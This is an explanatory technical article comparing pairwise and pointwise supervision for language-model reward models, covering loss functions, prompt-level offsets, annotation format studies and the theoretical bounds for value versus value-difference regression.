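# Choosing between pairwise and pointwise supervision for reward models, task by task

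## What a reward model is, and where pairs and single scores enter

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers to a prompt, and developers use the results to train another model or filter its answers. Developers build one when they cannot write down what makes an answer good. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but no simple program can check whether a summary is faithful and readable. So people, or another language model, judge a sample of answers, and the reward model learns to predict those judgments for other answers. The policy is the language model that developers then train on these predictions.

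Much of the later work starts from the design of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (four answers give 6 pairs, nine give 36) and trained a network of 6 billion parameters to give the better answer in each pair the higher score. They made this network by removing the layer that turns a language model's internal state into words and having the model output one number instead. In the now-standard version, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, the score is the network's output at the last token of the answer, and developers discard the outputs at earlier tokens.

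*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of a trained reward model by the stage at which its scores come in. The simplest use is Best-of-N, in which developers sample N answers to a prompt, score them all, and return the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. In filtering, a language model generates a large batch of training examples, and developers use the reward model's scores to choose which ones to keep for fine-tuning. In policy training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers that score well. InstructGPT's developers did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a policy trained hard against an imperfect reward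 model tends to produce answers the reward model overrates.

PPO needs a second learned network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers, and the reward model scores every one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the group average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The update therefore depends on how an answer scores relative to the rest of its group, even when the reward model gives each answer a single score.

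### Two losses on one example

A loss is the number that training reduces. Two losses matter most here, and the difference between them is easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" Answer A explains that water expands and becomes less dense as it freezes. Answer B says that ice floats because it is cold. One annotator rates A at 4 and B at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Another annotator sees the two answers side by side and prefers A. Halfway through training, the reward model gives A a score of 3.5 and B a score of 2.5.

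The pairwise loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is the logistic function (the sigmoid) of their score difference:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The difference is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so the predicted chance that annotators prefer A is about 73%, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 (with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.693 if the scores were equal and 1.313 if A scored 1 point lower instead. As A's lead grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

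The usual loss for ratings is the squared error, averaged over the answers:

loss = (score − rating)²

The squared error is (3.5 − 4)² = 0.25 for A and (2.5 − 2)² = 0.25 for B, so the average loss is 0.25. The loss reaches zero only when the scores are exactly 4 and 2, and it rises again if training overshoots those values.

Now add 5 to both scores, so that A has 8.5 and B has 7.5.

| | Scores 3.5 and 2.5 | Scores 8.5 and 7.5 |
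|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 1 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Squared-error loss on the ratings | 0.25 | 25.25 |

The pairwise loss is unchanged because the 5 cancels in the subtraction. The rating loss is a hundred times larger. A prompt-level offset is an amount, like this 5, added equally to the scores of all answers to one prompt. It doesn't change the order of the answers or the gaps between their scores. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the offset, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

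In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) formalise the idea by splitting the true reward for an answer *a* to a prompt *x* into two parts, r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x), where f depends on the answer and b on the prompt alone. The term b can take any value. For example, it could reflect an annotator grading every answer to one prompt a point too harshly. They note that adding b changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the best policy under the usual training objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model.

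The second half of that claim is less obvious than the first, but the algebra is short. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the form of the best policy: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding b to every reward multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, exp(b/β), and the rescaling removes it again. (The "offset" in their title is something else, a required gap between two answers.)

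Whether the offset matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N picks answer A in the example with or without the extra 5. GRPO cancels the offset, because it subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 3.5 and 2.5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become +1 and −1, as do 8.5 and 7.5. Filtering can change, though, because a rule that keeps every answer scoring above 6 rejects both answers without the offset and keeps both with it, including the one about ice being cold. Any comparison of scores across prompts depends on the offset, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine.

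The InstructGPT paper handles part of this by hand. Shifting the rewards doesn't change its loss, so before starting PPO it adds a constant to the reward model's output to make the labelers' demonstrations score zero on average. This sets the overall level but doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

### Three kinds of reward model

The network described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number for an answer and no text. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score or a verdict, and can be pairwise or pointwise.

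In the pairwise form, the model receives an instruction, the prompt and both answers, and produces a label, A or B. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic training loss as −log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. More recent versions write out their reasoning about the two answers before choosing a label. A language model not trained for this task can also do it, given a suitable instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known instruction from the chat benchmark MT-Bench to compare the two answers, ignore their order and length, and end with A, B or a tie.

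A pointwise generative reward model reads one answer, writes a critique and ends with a score. The critique is sampled at random, so the same answer can get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, and developers can average several runs to get a steadier score. The natural training data are ratings of single answers, which *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes as more costly to collect at scale than comparisons. Its method doesn't need such ratings, and neither does *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which trains a pointwise scorer from comparisons alone.

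| | Training data | Input when judging | Output | Calls to rank N answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Usually comparisons; sometimes ratings | Prompt and one answer | One number | N |
| Pairwise generative model | Comparisons | Prompt and two answers | Written assessment and a verdict | N(N − 1)/2 if it judges every pair |
| Pointwise generative model | Ratings; in some recent methods, comparisons | Prompt and one answer, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria) | Written critique and a score | N |

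For eight answers, the last column comes to 8, 28 and 8. Tournaments and fixed reference answers reduce the 28. A few systems read all the candidates together instead of one or two at a time. *RewardAnything* (2025), for example, describes a model that scores and ranks them all in a single call. The drawback of this listwise judging, as Song and colleagues point out, is that an answer's score can change when the other candidates change.

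### Four places to choose a format

A developer building a reward model chooses between pairs and single answers at four separate points, and the choices can differ. The common labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" therefore don't fully describe a reward model.

Pairs and single scores first enter when annotators label the data, either by comparing two answers or by rating one at a time. A project can collect both kinds of label. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers, graded their overall quality from 1 to 7, and marked faults such as made-up facts. The reward model was trained on the rankings.

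The loss format is whether the training loss uses single scores or differences between scores for the same prompt. Ratings work with either. Lee and colleagues list several teams that had numerical ratings but converted them into pairs. Cui and colleagues, for instance, turned ratings written by GPT-4 into preference pairs and trained with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can also keep the ratings and train the reward model to match the difference between them. In the ice example, the ratings are 2 apart and the scores 1 apart, so the squared error on the difference is 1, with or without the extra 5. Labels of right and wrong can also be turned into pairs by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the result is still a Bradley-Terry model, even though somebody checked each solution on its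 own.

Converting pairs into single scores is harder than the reverse. "A is better than B" gives no absolute score for either response, so a squared-error loss has no target until someone supplies one. The pairwise generative model fits this part of the scheme badly because it has no scores to subtract and its loss is computed on the verdict itself.

The judging format is whether the trained model sees one answer or two. The label "pairwise" is most misleading here. The Bradley-Terry loss takes pairs, but, as *GRAM* (2025) observes, developers use the trained scalar model to score single answers. Even during training, InstructGPT's reward model processed each answer separately, and the comparison came afterwards, when one score was subtracted from the other. A pairwise generative model does need to see two answers, and Jian and colleagues count that as a limitation because it cannot grade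 a single answer.

Reward construction, the last of the four, is the rule that turns judgments into the number the policy is trained on. A scalar model's score can be used directly, but a pairwise judge needs a separate rule. Wang and colleagues describe a common choice, in which the policy produces one reference answer by always taking its most likely next token. The judge compares each sampled answer with that reference, and the reward is the probability of the verdict that the sample is better. Their own proposal has the judge compare the sampled answers with one another. Its simplest version rewards each answer according to its number of wins, and the number of judging calls rises steeply with the size of the group. Both rules convert comparisons into single numbers, which GRPO then converts back into relative ones before any weight changes.

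The standard system, which most people would call pairwise, uses pairs in its labels and loss, and single answers in its judging and rewards. Cui and colleagues' reward model differs only in its labels, which start as ratings. A claim that "pairwise works better" is hard to use without knowing which of these four places the researchers varied and whether they held the other three fixed.

### Should the format follow the task?

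Amini and colleagues observe that single scores are easy to get for some tasks. A classifier can grade a text for toxicity or positive sentiment, and a program can evaluate code automatically. The quality of a summary or a dialogue response depends on several things at once (coherence, faithfulness and conciseness, in their example), and it is easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer. A team that trains one model on both kinds of task might reasonably want scores for the code and comparisons for the summaries.

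But that argument applies only to labels. It doesn't settle whether the team should also use two losses, show the reward model one answer for code and two for summaries, or build the reward differently in each case. The team could instead collect the cheapest labels for each task, convert them all into pairs, and use a single scalar model from there on. Another option is to keep the format fixed and change the criteria, so that the model scores a summary for faithfulness and a joke for humor, one answer at a time in both cases. Researchers tend to call this "task-adaptive" too, although it involves no choice between pairs and single scores. A practitioner therefore has to decide whether the format should depend on the task at all and, if so, at which of the four places.

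## Deciding whether to collect ratings or comparisons

The label format is the hardest of the four choices to reverse. A team can change its loss or its judging format using data it already has, but changing the label format means paying annotators again.

A team can use ratings of answers A and B to work out which is better, roughly by how much, and whether both are good or both are bad. It can also compare answers to different prompts, provided a 4 means the same thing from every annotator and on every prompt. A comparison records only which of two answers is better, not by how much or whether either is good. However, a harsh annotator and a generous one can agree on the order even if they would give the answers different ratings.

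Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that ratings from people aren't necessarily better than comparisons, even though ratings can be turned into comparisons and comparisons can't be turned into ratings. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that processing data cannot add information to it. A comparison therefore couldn't contain more information than two ratings if people compared things by rating each one in their heads and then subtracting. But if people judge pairs in some other way, a direct comparison could be more accurate than one worked out from two ratings.

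### Seven tasks in both formats

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to rate items by typing a number for each, or to compare the same items in pairs by picking the one with the larger number. They then converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. The figures below come from the later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

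| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
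| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the error is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.)

Comparisons had the lower error on six of the seven tasks, by a wide margin for circles and piano notes and by very little for spelling. Ratings had slightly lower error on taglines. In that task, workers judged short pieces of writing for originality, clarity and relevance, so it is probably the closest of the seven to judging a chatbot's answers. But the tagline result is weak evidence for either method, because in the 2014 version comparisons had the lower error, 29% against 31%. Comparisons also took less time on every task, but the times are for a whole task rather than one answer, and workers who saw the items in pairs may have had fewer answers to give.

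### Why the choice turns on noise

A comparison is only one bit, while a rating can take many values, so the format with the lower error per answer may not give better estimates overall. Shah and colleagues therefore ask which format gives better estimates after a team pools many answers.

In their model, each of *d* items has a true quality. A rating is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the annotator picks the first item if the total is above zero. (This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry with bell-curve noise.) A team collects *n* answers and spreads them evenly over the items or pairs. The minimax error is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. Per item, it comes to:

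ratings: σ_c² × d/n

comparisons: between b_low × σ² × d/n and b_high × σ² × d/n

The multipliers b_low and b_high depend on the noise and on how widely the qualities range, but not on *d* or *n*. With 100 items and 1,000 answers, d/n is 0.1 in both formulas, and doubling the number of answers halves both errors. Once there are enough answers for the formulas to hold, the number of items and answers doesn't affect which method is better. Comparisons are better if b_high × σ² is below σ_c², and ratings are better if b_low × σ² is above σ_c².

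The gap between those two conditions is wide. The 2014 version gives explicit constants, which put the multiplier between about 0.00002 and 10,000 if σ equals the largest quality score. That range is too wide for a team to choose a format by plugging in its noise levels. The theory does support the simpler approach that Shah and colleagues recommend, which is to collect a few samples in each format where the true answer is known and measure the noise.

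They also checked the pooled estimates on the three tasks whose data allowed it, by repeatedly drawing five workers from each format. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the two formats had similar noise, ratings gave the lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

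For reward models, this analysis applies only to the answers to one prompt at a time. It requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other, and annotators don't compare answers to different prompts.

### When the order of answers is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a different objection to comparisons, which applies even if annotators make no mistakes. Suppose a developer tests two models on three prompts to choose between them. The last column shows how much the developer would pay for the better answer instead of the worse one.

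| Prompt | Better answer | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Which painkillers are safe with blood thinners? | Model A (B recommends a dangerous combination) | $50 |
| Make this email more polite | Model B (slightly warmer) | $1 |
| Suggest a title for my talk | Model B (slightly catchier) | $1 |

B wins two of the three comparisons, but A has the higher total value because its one win is worth $50 and B's two wins are worth $2 together. If A's win were worth only $1.50, B would be the right choice, yet the three comparison labels would be the same.

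Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result generalises this. No algorithm that uses only comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every set of available models and every set of preferences. The proof uses two developers who agree about which answer is better on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so that one prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B. Their comparison data are identical, so any such algorithm gives them both the same model, and at least one of them doesn't get the model they prefer.

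The result assumes that the preferences belong to one person, the developer, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between people. It also assumes that these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is preferred. Together these conditions make the value of a model a sum over prompts. Finally, the result requires a trade-off between prompts, because if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum show that such trade-offs occur in training. When they ran direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, the loss was higher at the end than at the start on 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked.

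Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another, in a unit that means the same thing on every prompt. The developer needs the size of that gap but not the absolute quality of each answer, because adding the same amount to every answer's score on a prompt doesn't change which model is best. Ratings don't automatically provide such a unit. On a scale of 1 to 5 the largest possible gap is 4, so five one-point improvements in style would outweigh the dangerous medical answer.

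### Whether more annotators or graded labels help

A team might estimate how much better one answer is than another by asking many people to compare them. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer, the gap is presumably larger than if 55% do. The Bradley-Terry model is based on this inference, which is correct if annotators waver more when a difference matters less to them.

Whitfill and Slocum object that agreement can reflect how easy a difference is to see. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious typo, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. In the example above, suppose 95% of annotators prefer B's email and B's title, while only 90% notice the drug interaction and prefer A's first answer. Bradley-Terry converts a 95% win rate into a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and a 90% win rate into 2.20. Model B's two wins now total 5.89 against A's 2.20, so the extra annotators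 have made the wrong choice look more certain. Most preference datasets have only one comparison per pair, so they don't record these win rates directly, although a reward model may learn something about them by pooling similar pairs.

When annotators also want different things, the loss can be large. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures it as *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews a lower bound for the case where each annotator contributes one comparison and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model. Whatever rule the team uses to combine the comparisons, some set of preferences gives a distortion of at least about η/2, where η is higher the more reliably annotators pick the answer they value more. At η = 10, the policy could achieve as little as a fifth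 of the possible utility. The bound gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because inconsistency in their choices is the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one answer to another. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't estimate the loss on ordinary data.

Graded labels help more directly, making the impossibility result less damaging, though they don't remove it. Annotators can mark an answer as slightly, moderately or significantly better, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits such labels with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Its models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on held-out data, which is a lenient measure. In the three-prompt example, one "significantly better" for A against two "slightly better" for B would probably be enough to select A. If B had twenty slight wins instead, the choice would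 be unclear, because the labels don't specify how many slight improvements equal a significant one.

### Asking annotators what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask labelers how much money the gap between two answers is worth. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from two existing chat datasets. For each pair, they chose the better answer and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the other. Labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. To keep labelers who named larger amounts from dominating, the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. Only one labeler judged each training pair, and on a small separate set the labelers' judgments matched about 67% of the time.

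The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Training on comparisons favored the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and training on stated amounts did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time, and training on comparisons did so 33% of the time. This is good evidence that the amounts contain real information. It also suggests that comparisons alone are often good enough, at least when models differ on so few prompts.

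The results from full fine-tuning are weaker. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human comparisons and on stated amounts, then checked how often each version favored the preferred answer in held-out pairs. The rates were 51.1% for comparisons and 51.6% for stated amounts, both close to chance. When they weighted each pair by its stated value, the rates were 52.8% and 56.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of wins against GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. That is about 55% more wins but only 2.1 percentage points, and the paper reports no uncertainty for it. Results also varied widely with the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. At one setting, stated amounts raised held-out accuracy from 50% to 65%, and at another, both methods scored 34%, below chance. On pairs that differed mainly in style, comparisons did better, with 66.7% against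 55.6% for stated amounts. Whitfill and Slocum regard effort spent on style as wasted, but it might be useful to a team training a model to edit prose.

### Cost, ties and drift

The best matched data on annotation time come from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. The comparisons were more consistent. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly, but on only 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers converted their ratings into comparisons. However, the comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7, mainly because each expert compared 612 pairs and rated 50 paintings.

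Agreement per hour therefore looks quite different from agreement per judgment. A ranking from one expert's comparisons, which took about 7.2 hours, had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and reached 0.910. Each figure uses the full panel in its own format as the reference, so it measures stability, not correctness. The study also probably collected more comparisons than it needed, since a simulation with a model's judgments suggested that far fewer pairs would have produced nearly the same ranking. Still, a team that looked only at agreement would have missed that comparisons took each expert about fifteen times as long as ratings.

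Reading time matters too, especially for long chatbot answers. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons were more reliable than ratings but not significantly faster, because reading the captions took up much of the roughly 10 seconds per judgment. Showing several answers together and asking for a score on each can reduce reading time. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried this with professional translators in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100. Annotators' consistency with themselves did not improve. This layout is attractive for reward models because it yields both ratings and a ranking from a single reading of the prompt.

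Ties cause problems in both formats. A coarse rating scale produces them whenever two answers fall in the same band, while a comparison without a tie option forces annotators to guess. When the option is offered, annotators use it very unevenly. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the tie rate ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who chose ties more often agreed less with the consensus. Clear definitions probably help. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, two of which were kinds of tie, and all three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items.

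A team that keeps ties can model them with Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry, which Zhao and colleagues use:

P(tie) = ν × exp((q_A + q_B)/2) / [exp(q_A) + exp(q_B) + ν × exp((q_A + q_B)/2)]

Here q_A and q_B are the two scores, and ν reflects how readily annotators call a tie. With ν = 1, equal scores give a one-in-three chance of a tie, and a gap of 4 reduces it to about 12%.

Drift, in which annotators use the scale differently from each other or change their standards over time, mostly affects ratings. Zhao and colleagues gave each expert reference paintings for the scale before rating began and kept them available throughout, but experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. A simple precaution is to have the same annotator rate all the answers to a prompt, so that a harsh or generous annotator shifts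 all of that prompt's scores equally. This doesn't correct for annotators who spread their scores more or less widely than others. Whitfill and Slocum partly correct for that by dividing by each annotator's standard deviation.

### A pilot for each task

A team can't rely on results from circles, paintings and translations to decide what to do for its own tasks, because agreement varies a lot even within one kind of task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared long research reports, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts. A team can do a trial run on public data that includes both ratings and comparisons, such as HelpSteer2-Preference or the data from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which has 31,250 annotations of open-ended answers.

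Before starting, the team should check what it needs the labels for. If it plans to filter answers with a fixed cut-off, it needs at least some ratings, however accurate the comparisons turn out to be. Otherwise, a pilot can decide:

1. For each task, sample prompts with several answers each. Include some pairs where the right order is known, such as a correct program and a broken one, or a summary with and without a planted error.
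2. Collect both formats on the same answers and log the time. If the same people do both, have them rate first and compare after a break (Zhao and colleagues used two days). They may remember the answers, so with enough annotators it's cleaner to assign each person one format at random, as Shah and colleagues did.
3. Repeat some items later in the session, with the order of each pair reversed. Low agreement with one's own earlier label means noise, which a better format or more labels may reduce. High repeat agreement alongside low agreement between people means that they want different things. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who scored the similarity of two answers never moved more than one point out of five on a repeat, yet agreed only modestly with each other. Switching format may not fix that, and the same annotator's ratings and rankings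 can also conflict.
4. Convert the ratings into comparisons on the same pairs, count ties as half an error, and measure both formats against the known orders.
5. Compare the formats at equal cost. If a rating takes 60 seconds and a comparison takes 100, an hour buys 60 ratings or 36 comparisons. With four answers per prompt, that covers 15 prompts with ratings, or 6 prompts with every pair compared. Draw random subsets of labels that took the same number of hours in each format, fit a ranking to each subset, and choose the format whose rankings have fewer errors on the known pairs.

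## Deciding whether to train on scores or on differences

A team that has collected ratings can fit the reward model to each rating, or only to the gaps between the ratings of answers to the same prompt. Earlier experiments don't settle which is better. Lee and colleagues list several that conflict. Training on pairs beat fitting numerical values in a mathematical reasoning system, rStar-Math, and in ranking speech recordings by quality, while on Atari games neither method was consistently ahead. Their own preprint, from September 2026, compares the two methods on the same ratings and tries to work out when differences help. (They disclose that generative AI helped to write the proofs, and that at least two authors verified each AI-written one.)

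### Two losses for the same ratings

Suppose the data contain N_x prompts with N_a rated answers to each, which makes N = N_x × N_a ratings in total. Value regression (VR) fits the ratings themselves, and value difference regression (VDR) fits the gaps between them:

VR loss = average over all answers of [f(x, a) − r]²

VDR loss = average over all pairs of answers to the same prompt of [(f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′)]²

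Here f(x, a) is the reward model's score for answer *a* to prompt *x*, and r is the rating. If three answers have ratings of 5, 3 and 1 and the reward model scores them 8, 6 and 5, its errors are 3, 3 and 4, and the VR loss is (9 + 9 + 16)/3 = 11.3. The errors in the three gaps between pairs of answers are 0, 1 and 1, so the VDR loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

A program can compute the VDR loss without comparing every pair. It subtracts the prompt's average error (3.33 here) from each error, sums the squares, and multiplies by 2/(N_a − 1), which gives 0.67 again. The shortcut matters for large groups, because 512 answers make 130,816 pairs. Economists do a similar subtraction with panel data, for example to compare workers within each firm without explaining why some firms pay more overall.

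Lee and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, apart from an arbitrary offset for each prompt. This is a strong assumption, because anything the model can't represent must then affect all answers to a prompt equally. It fails, for example, if a different annotator rates each answer to a prompt and some annotators are harsher than others. Lee and colleagues leave open whether it holds for language models.

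They judge each method by its regret, which is the true reward lost by picking the answer with the highest predicted score instead of the best answer. An offset has no effect on regret, so VDR gives up nothing by ignoring it. Their theorems bound the squared error in the scores after subtracting each prompt's average, and a further result turns this into a bound on regret:

regret ≤ 2 × √(C − 1) × √(squared error)

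C is large when the training data rarely include the answers that the reward model might pick. If each such answer has a 1% chance of appearing, C is 100 and the multiplier is about 20. Any particular long answer from a language model is far less likely than that, so the bound is too loose to predict regret for a chatbot. The theory is more useful for showing which features of the data make each loss better or worse.

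### Choosing from a finite list of reward models

The simplest case is one in which training picks the best of M candidate reward models. Let F be the largest score any candidate gives, R_max the largest possible rating, σ² the variance of the noise in the ratings, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Leaving out constants, the bounds on the squared error are:

VR: 2ε + [(F² + F × R_max)/N_x + σ²/N] × log(M/δ)

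VDR: [F²/N_x + (σ² + F × R_max)/N] × log(M/δ)

The term ε is the average squared error of the candidate closest to the true reward. It includes any offset that the candidates can't represent, and no amount of data reduces it. The term doesn't appear in the VDR bound because the offsets cancel.

The term F²/N_x is the same for both methods and reflects how much prompts differ. Rating more answers to the same prompts doesn't reduce it, so a team needs new prompts. The noise term σ²/N shrinks with every rating, whichever prompt it belongs to. The logarithm grows slowly with the number of candidates. With δ at 5%, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it from 9.9 to 16.8.

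The remaining term, F × R_max, matters when offsets make the ratings much larger than the gaps between answers. VR divides it by the number of prompts, and VDR divides it by the number of ratings. With F = 1, R_max = 10 and 800 prompts with 8 answers each, the result is 0.0125 for VR and 0.0016 for VDR. These figures omit constant factors of 4 for VR and about 21 for VDR. With those included, VDR's term is smaller only when there are at least six answers per prompt. Both bounds are upper limits, so six isn't a precise threshold, but it is a reason not to assume that two answers per prompt are enough.

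VR can fail badly. Suppose there are two candidates, answer A with a true reward of 6 and answer B with a true reward of 5.

| | Score for A | Score for B | VR loss | VDR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

VR picks candidate 2, whose scores are close to the true rewards but in the wrong order. VDR picks candidate 1, whose scores are 5 too low but differ by the right amount. VR would still pick candidate 2 with more ratings of the same kind. Lee and colleagues prove that in some cases VR's regret never falls below a fixed level, while the chance that VDR has any regret shrinks exponentially as the number of prompts grows.

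### When differences carry little information

The finite case makes VDR look like the safer choice, but it isn't always better for a linear reward model, which computes a fixed list of *d* features for each answer and learns a weight for each one. VR's bound still includes ε and some related terms when there are offsets. Without offsets, the bounds are:

VR: σ²d/N + R_max² × α₀² × d/N²

VDR: σ²d_C/N + R_max² × α_C² × d_C/N²

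The number d_C counts the independent ways in which answers to the same prompt differ, so it is at most *d*. This makes VDR's leading term look smaller than VR's, but a sharper version of the VR bound replaces *d* with a number no larger than d_C. The two α terms measure how far the most unusual examples stand out from typical ones. When α is large, learning depends on a few rare examples, which are single answers for VR and pairs for VDR.

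Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem for VDR with a single prompt that has two possible answers. Let A be 0 for the common answer and 1 for the rare one, which has probability p. The only feature is 1 + A, so the reward model gives a score of θ(1 + A) and has only the weight θ to learn.

Suppose the true θ is 3, so the common answer is worth 3 and the rare one 6. A team rates 100 sampled answers, 99 copies of the common answer and one of the rare answer, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. Every rating improves VR's estimate of θ, because a rating of the common answer estimates θ and a rating of the rare one estimates 2θ. The variance of VR's estimate is 1/(99 × 1² + 1 × 2²) = 1/103, so the typical error is about 0.1.

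A pair of common answers gives VDR no information about θ, because both answers have the same score whatever θ is. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the rare answer, and all 99 use the same rating of it, so the noise in that rating doesn't average out. VDR's typical error is about 1.0, ten times VR's. As p shrinks, α₀ stays below 2, but α_C is 7.1 at p = 1% and grows without limit.

Adding an offset of −5 makes the average ratings −2 for the common answer and 1 for the rare one. VR can't represent the offset, so its estimate of θ becomes (99 × −2 + 2 × 1)/103 = −1.9. It therefore wrongly ranks the common answer higher, and extra ratings only make the estimate converge on the wrong value. VDR's estimate is still 3 on average, with the same typical error of 1.0. With a single prompt, adding a constant to the model would fix VR, but one constant can't correct for offsets that differ from prompt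 to prompt.

This is a bias-variance tradeoff. VR's estimate varies little but can be biased, while VDR's is unbiased but can be very noisy. VDR can also do better when there is no offset, for example when a feature is the same for all answers to a prompt and is non-zero on only a few prompts. VR has to learn that feature's weight from those prompts, while VDR can ignore it.

### Varying the offset and the mix of answers

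Lee and colleagues varied both problems in a simulation with 200 prompts and 8 rated answers to each. An answer's value depended on a property with two settings. At each prompt, the sampling rule favored one setting and chose the other with probability δ. They also added offsets of typical size β, relative to a real signal of typical size 1. The table gives VR's regret minus VDR's regret, so negative numbers mean VR did better.

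| Chance of the less common setting (δ) | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 0.10 | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

Without offsets, VR had slightly lower regret than VDR in all eight versions of the problem at every δ above zero. With δ at 0.02, an offset a quarter the size of the signal made the two methods roughly equal, and larger offsets raised VR's regret by far more than its original advantage. A team that isn't sure whether its ratings contain offsets would therefore lose little by choosing VDR in most of these settings.

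The exception is δ = 0, where all answers to a prompt have the same setting. No pair of answers then showed which setting was better, so VDR's regret was 0.57 to 0.84 higher, even with the largest offsets.

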